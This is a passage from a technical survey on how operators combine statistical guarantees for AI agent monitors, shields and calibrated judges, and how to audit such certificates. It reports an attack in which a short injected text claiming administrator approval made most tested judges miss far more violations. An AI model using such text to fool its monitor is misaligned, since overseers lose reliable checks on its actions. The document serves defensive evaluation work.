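Scarbro and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk over a whole run when perception is perfect. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most λ, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the agent always has an allowed action. With the strictest setting they tested, a λ of 10%, the limit over 30 steps is 96%. Requiring more certainty about the aircraft's position made failures less likely in their tests, but it also enlarged the sets, and the aircraft more often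 got stuck with no allowed action.

### Which guarantees can be added

The certificate adds two high-probability bounds. For example, if one type of failure has probability at most 1% with 99% confidence, and another has probability at most 3% with 96% confidence, then the probability of either is at most 4% with 95% confidence. The union bound justifies adding the failure probabilities, and also adding the chances that an unlucky sample makes each bound wrong (1% and 4%). It doesn't require independence, so both bounds can be computed from the same runs.

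Guarantees on average risk can also be added, but the sum bounds only the average. Suppose the operator had set the judge's threshold with conformal risk control at 3%. The shield's bound implies an average risk of at most 1% + 1% = 2%, so the combined average is at most 5%, or just under 6% with the allowance for new kinds of run. This average doesn't bound the risk at the threshold the operator actually deployed. If the operator knows only that the judge's average risk is 3%, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its risk is at most 3%/0.05, or 60%. If the runs are independent, the operator can get a much tighter bound, but has to calculate it separately.

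Limits with different denominators must be converted to a common one before they are added. For example, if a judge misses at most 3% of leaks and at most 10% of runs contain a leak, the judge's misses affect at most 0.3% of runs. That limit can then be added to the limit for a shield that fails in at most 1% of runs, for a total of 1.3% of runs.

Limiting false alarms does not limit misses, so false alarms need their own error budget. If the judge interrupts at most 5% of acceptable runs and the chain interrupts at most 3%, together they interrupt at most 8%.

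The operator also cannot multiply the miss rates of two judges unless their errors are independent. Ray gives the limits for a monitor that blocks whenever any judge raises an alarm. If two judges miss 10% and 20% of violations, the monitor misses between 0% and 10%, depending on how often both judges miss the same violation. Multiplying the rates would give 2%. If the judges wrongly flag 5% and 8% of acceptable actions, the monitor blocks between 8% and 13% of them. In the worst case, the second judge catches no violations that the first misses, and all its false alarms are on actions the first would have allowed.

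#### An allowance for attacks

The budget so far assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. Ray proves that an operator can restore a certificate against a limited attack. Before calibration, the operator subtracts from the target the most that the attack could add to the miss rate. In the per-step version, a 5% limit over 40 steps leaves 0.125% per step, so this correction works only if the attack's effect is smaller than that.

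The measured effects are far larger. Ray added to each judge's input a fixed 16-token text suggesting that an administrator had approved the action. At a threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. If one office run in ten contains a leak and an attacker can add such text to all of those runs, the run-level risk rises by 2 to 6 points, which is most or all of the judge's 3%, even if the attacker causes no new leaks. The experiment used only 35 violations, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. It also tested just one text, while the theorem needs an upper limit that holds for every text an attacker could use. Without such a limit, the operator should state that the certificate excludes attacks on the judge.

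### Testing the finished system

The operator can also test the whole system at once, with everything switched on. If 299 independent runs contain no missed violation, the rate of missed violations is below 1% with 95% confidence. Adding the allowance for new kinds of run raises this bound to just under 2%. That is much stronger than the 5% from combining the parts, and it takes fewer runs. The test also covers failures that the operator forgot to budget for, as long as the people labelling the runs can recognise them.

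A good system can still produce violations in a sample. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in 299 runs is only 22%. The operator can allow some violations, since two in 299 runs still give an upper limit of about 2.1%, well under 5%. But the operator has to fix the number of runs in advance.

Direct testing still has an advantage when both approaches use the same 500 recordings to set the threshold. The next table compares separate limits for the shield and the judge with a single 4% limit on any missed violation. The last two rows use the four-score judge from the earlier table of 1,000 runs, on the assumption that the shield never fails and that the 500 runs have the same proportions as the 1,000.

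| | Separate limits | One limit for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest runs, if all are clean | 459 | 74 |
| Failures permitted in 500 runs | 8 by the judge, none by the shield | 12 of any kind |
| Highest permitted threshold | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Acceptable runs interrupted | 45% | 13% |

If the monitor acts on scores of 0.2 or more, it misses 10 of the 500 runs, which exceeds the separate limit but not the single one. Splitting the budget therefore more than triples the number of acceptable runs the monitor interrupts. A judge with finer scores would narrow the gap, but it still couldn't use any budget the shield left over.

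### When separate limits are worth the cost

Composition helps most when violations are rare. To show directly that fewer than 0.1% of runs contain a missed leak, the operator needs 2,995 clean runs. The operator can instead multiply two limits. If 368 runs with the judge silent contain no leaks, at most 1% of runs contain one, with 97.5% confidence. If the judge then catches the leaks in 36 runs where people planted them, it misses at most 10% of leaky runs, again with 97.5% confidence. The product is 0.1% with 95% confidence, from 404 runs in total. This holds only if the planted leaks are like the ones the assistant would really cause. If they are easier to spot, the 10% limit is wrong, and the 368 clean runs contain no real leaks to check it against.

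The shield helps with rare failures in a different way, because its proof covers every sequence of payments the assistant might propose, including those no test contained. Without a shield, showing that the assistant breaks the payment cap in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The proof still depends on the inputs being right, but a program can check many thousands of account numbers and dates without running the assistant.

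Composition also saves work when a part changes. If the bank replaces its payment interface, the operator can repeat the automatic audit and keep the 500 labelled runs, provided the change doesn't affect what the assistant writes in emails. Replacing the judge takes little work under either approach when an alarm ends the run, because the new judge can score the old recordings. But each attempt adds to the chance of error. If the operator certifies three judges in turn on the same runs, each with a 4% chance of a misleading result, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can reach 12%.

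Sometimes nobody can test the whole system because different companies own the parts. The bank might certify its account data and a security vendor might certify its judge, without either sharing records. The operator can add the two limits only if both apply to the office assistant's runs. A vendor's test on other customers' emails doesn't establish that its limit applies to those runs.

For most operators, separate limits are more useful for finding the part that needs work, while a direct test is better evidence for the final claim. An operator who plans to report whichever limit is lower has to split the 5% confidence budget between the two.

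### How far published systems combine the methods

No published system discussed here has a proven limit on missed violations that covers a shield and a calibrated judge together. Ray proves results for each, but in separate theorems, and the experiments test only the judges.

ToolChain-CRC combines whole-run calibration with a sequential alarm. If the alarm only stops runs, the limit on accepted failures still holds, because stopping runs can only reduce the number of accepted failures. But Opoku and Banahene also let the agent retrieve again or call a safer tool after an alarm, and their calibration data don't cover what happens after those actions.

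ProbGuard combines a learned Markov chain with an intervention that re-prompts the agent. Its PAC bound covers only the chain's predictions, so it does not guarantee the drop in unsafe runs that Wang and colleagues measured after re-prompting.

Tether, which enforces written rules on an agent's commands, has the strongest proofs of the group. A calibrated judge could cover some of the content-based attacks that Sistla and colleagues exclude. The operator would have to measure how often the judge misses attacks with Tether running, and set aside a separate share of the budget for those misses.

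#### SafePath

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025), a driving system, shows how a guarantee can be lost between two stages. It uses one language model to propose several paths for a car and a second to choose among them as in a multiple-choice test. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 5,000 examples, keeps every path that the second model considers probable enough. If the remaining paths are similar, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If they differ too much, a person takes over.

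The first theorem states that the remaining set contains at least one safe path with probability 1 − α. It assumes that the recorded paths used for calibration were all safe and that the proposals include a safe path. In the experiment that measured coverage, the researchers themselves added the recorded path to the proposals.

The second theorem states that the path the car takes is safe with the same probability, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 90% of scenes the set contains one safe path and one that runs a red light without a predicted collision. The first theorem's guarantee holds at 90%, but if the car picks between the two paths at random, it takes a safe one only 45% of the time. The argument works if similar paths are always equally safe, which Doula and colleagues build into their definition of similarity. But their software measures similarity by comparing text descriptions,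 which can be nearly identical even when one path is safe and the other isn't.

The guarantee contributed little to the good measured results. On recorded city driving, the average collision rate was 0.13%, compared with 0.20% without the conformal stage. The researchers ran that comparison with α at 30%, which allows the set to contain no safe path in three out of ten decisions, and with a similarity threshold so low that no case went to a person. With a stricter threshold and α at 10%, people would have taken over in 35% of cases.

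The closed-loop test had ten simulated drives of 100 decisions each. SafePath had a success rate of 98%, compared with 73% for an earlier planner. The 98% can't be a share of ten drives, so it is probably the share of individual decisions that succeeded. Even if all ten drives had no collisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of drives with a collision would be 26%.

| System | Parts combined | What the proofs limit | Main gap |
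|---|---|---|---|
| ToolChain-CRC | Whole-run calibration and a sequential alarm | Accepted failures on average; the alarm's false alarms | What the agent does after an alarm |
| ProbGuard | Learned chain and intervention | Prediction error, given enough runs | Violations with the monitor on |
| Tether | Written rules and traced commands | Violations of the written policy | Harm that depends on content |
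| Taxiing shield | Conformal perception and a shield | Run-level risk with perfect perception | Risk with real perception |
| SafePath | Conformal path selection and human takeover | Sets with no safe path | Safety of the path taken |

### Judging a certificate

Two recent reporting standards help outsiders check such claims. Ray's standard has four items: the rules and the facts the monitor trusts; the target rates of misses and false blocks; whether the agent can tell that the monitor blocked it, with paired reruns; and the calibration population, with any allowance for attacks.

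Gao's Operational Validity Contract has eight fields, which record what the monitor predicts, what information was visible at that moment, which cases count as the same, when the monitor acts, what counts as one unit, what simpler method it was compared with, how the threshold was set, and what the monitor costs. Changing any field requires a new argument that the old evidence still applies. Gao also ranks claims in three levels. At the lowest, a model's activations help rank new cases. At the next, they improve on a good monitor that uses only visible information. Only the highest level supports a working alarm, and none of Gao's four test settings reached it.

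Neither list has an item for the accuracy of the labels or for when to withdraw a certificate. The following procedure adds both.

1. State the event and its denominator, then recalculate the limit from the raw counts. The office assistant's 3% for judge misses is a share of all runs. If one run in ten contains a leak, it permits the judge to miss 30% of leaky runs. A reader should also check whether the limit is an average or holds with a stated confidence.

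2. Find out where the calibration runs came from, which version of the agent produced them and which parts of the monitor were on. Count independent cases, and look for overlap with the judge's training data. In one of Gao's datasets, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Removing them barely changed the detection rate, from 71.9% to 70.7% at a 5% false-alarm budget, but nobody could have known that without checking.

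3. Have a second person relabel a sample of runs, including runs marked acceptable. If the original reviewers overlook one leak in five, 8 recorded misses stand for about 10 real ones, and the office assistant's judge no longer qualifies.

4. Ask what share of acceptable runs the monitor interrupts and what share of the runs it lets finish contain a failure. Opoku and Banahene include the intervention rate in their own reporting list.

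5. Look for runs made with the complete monitor switched on, including its messages and retries, and for repeated runs without it that show the ordinary variation.

6. Check the conditions for withdrawal. A new model, tool, judge or threshold should suspend the certificate until someone shows that the old evidence still applies. It should also expire on a fixed date, because waiting for proof of harm is too slow. Suppose the operator labels 100 live runs each month and withdraws the 5% certificate only after 10 or more misses, the smallest number that would be clear evidence of a rate above 5%. If the true rate had doubled to 10%, this rule would still keep the certificate 45% of the time. Renewing it only when the 100 runs contain at most one miss would keep it less than 0.1% of the time, though a system with a true rate of 1% would also fail to renew in about one month in four.
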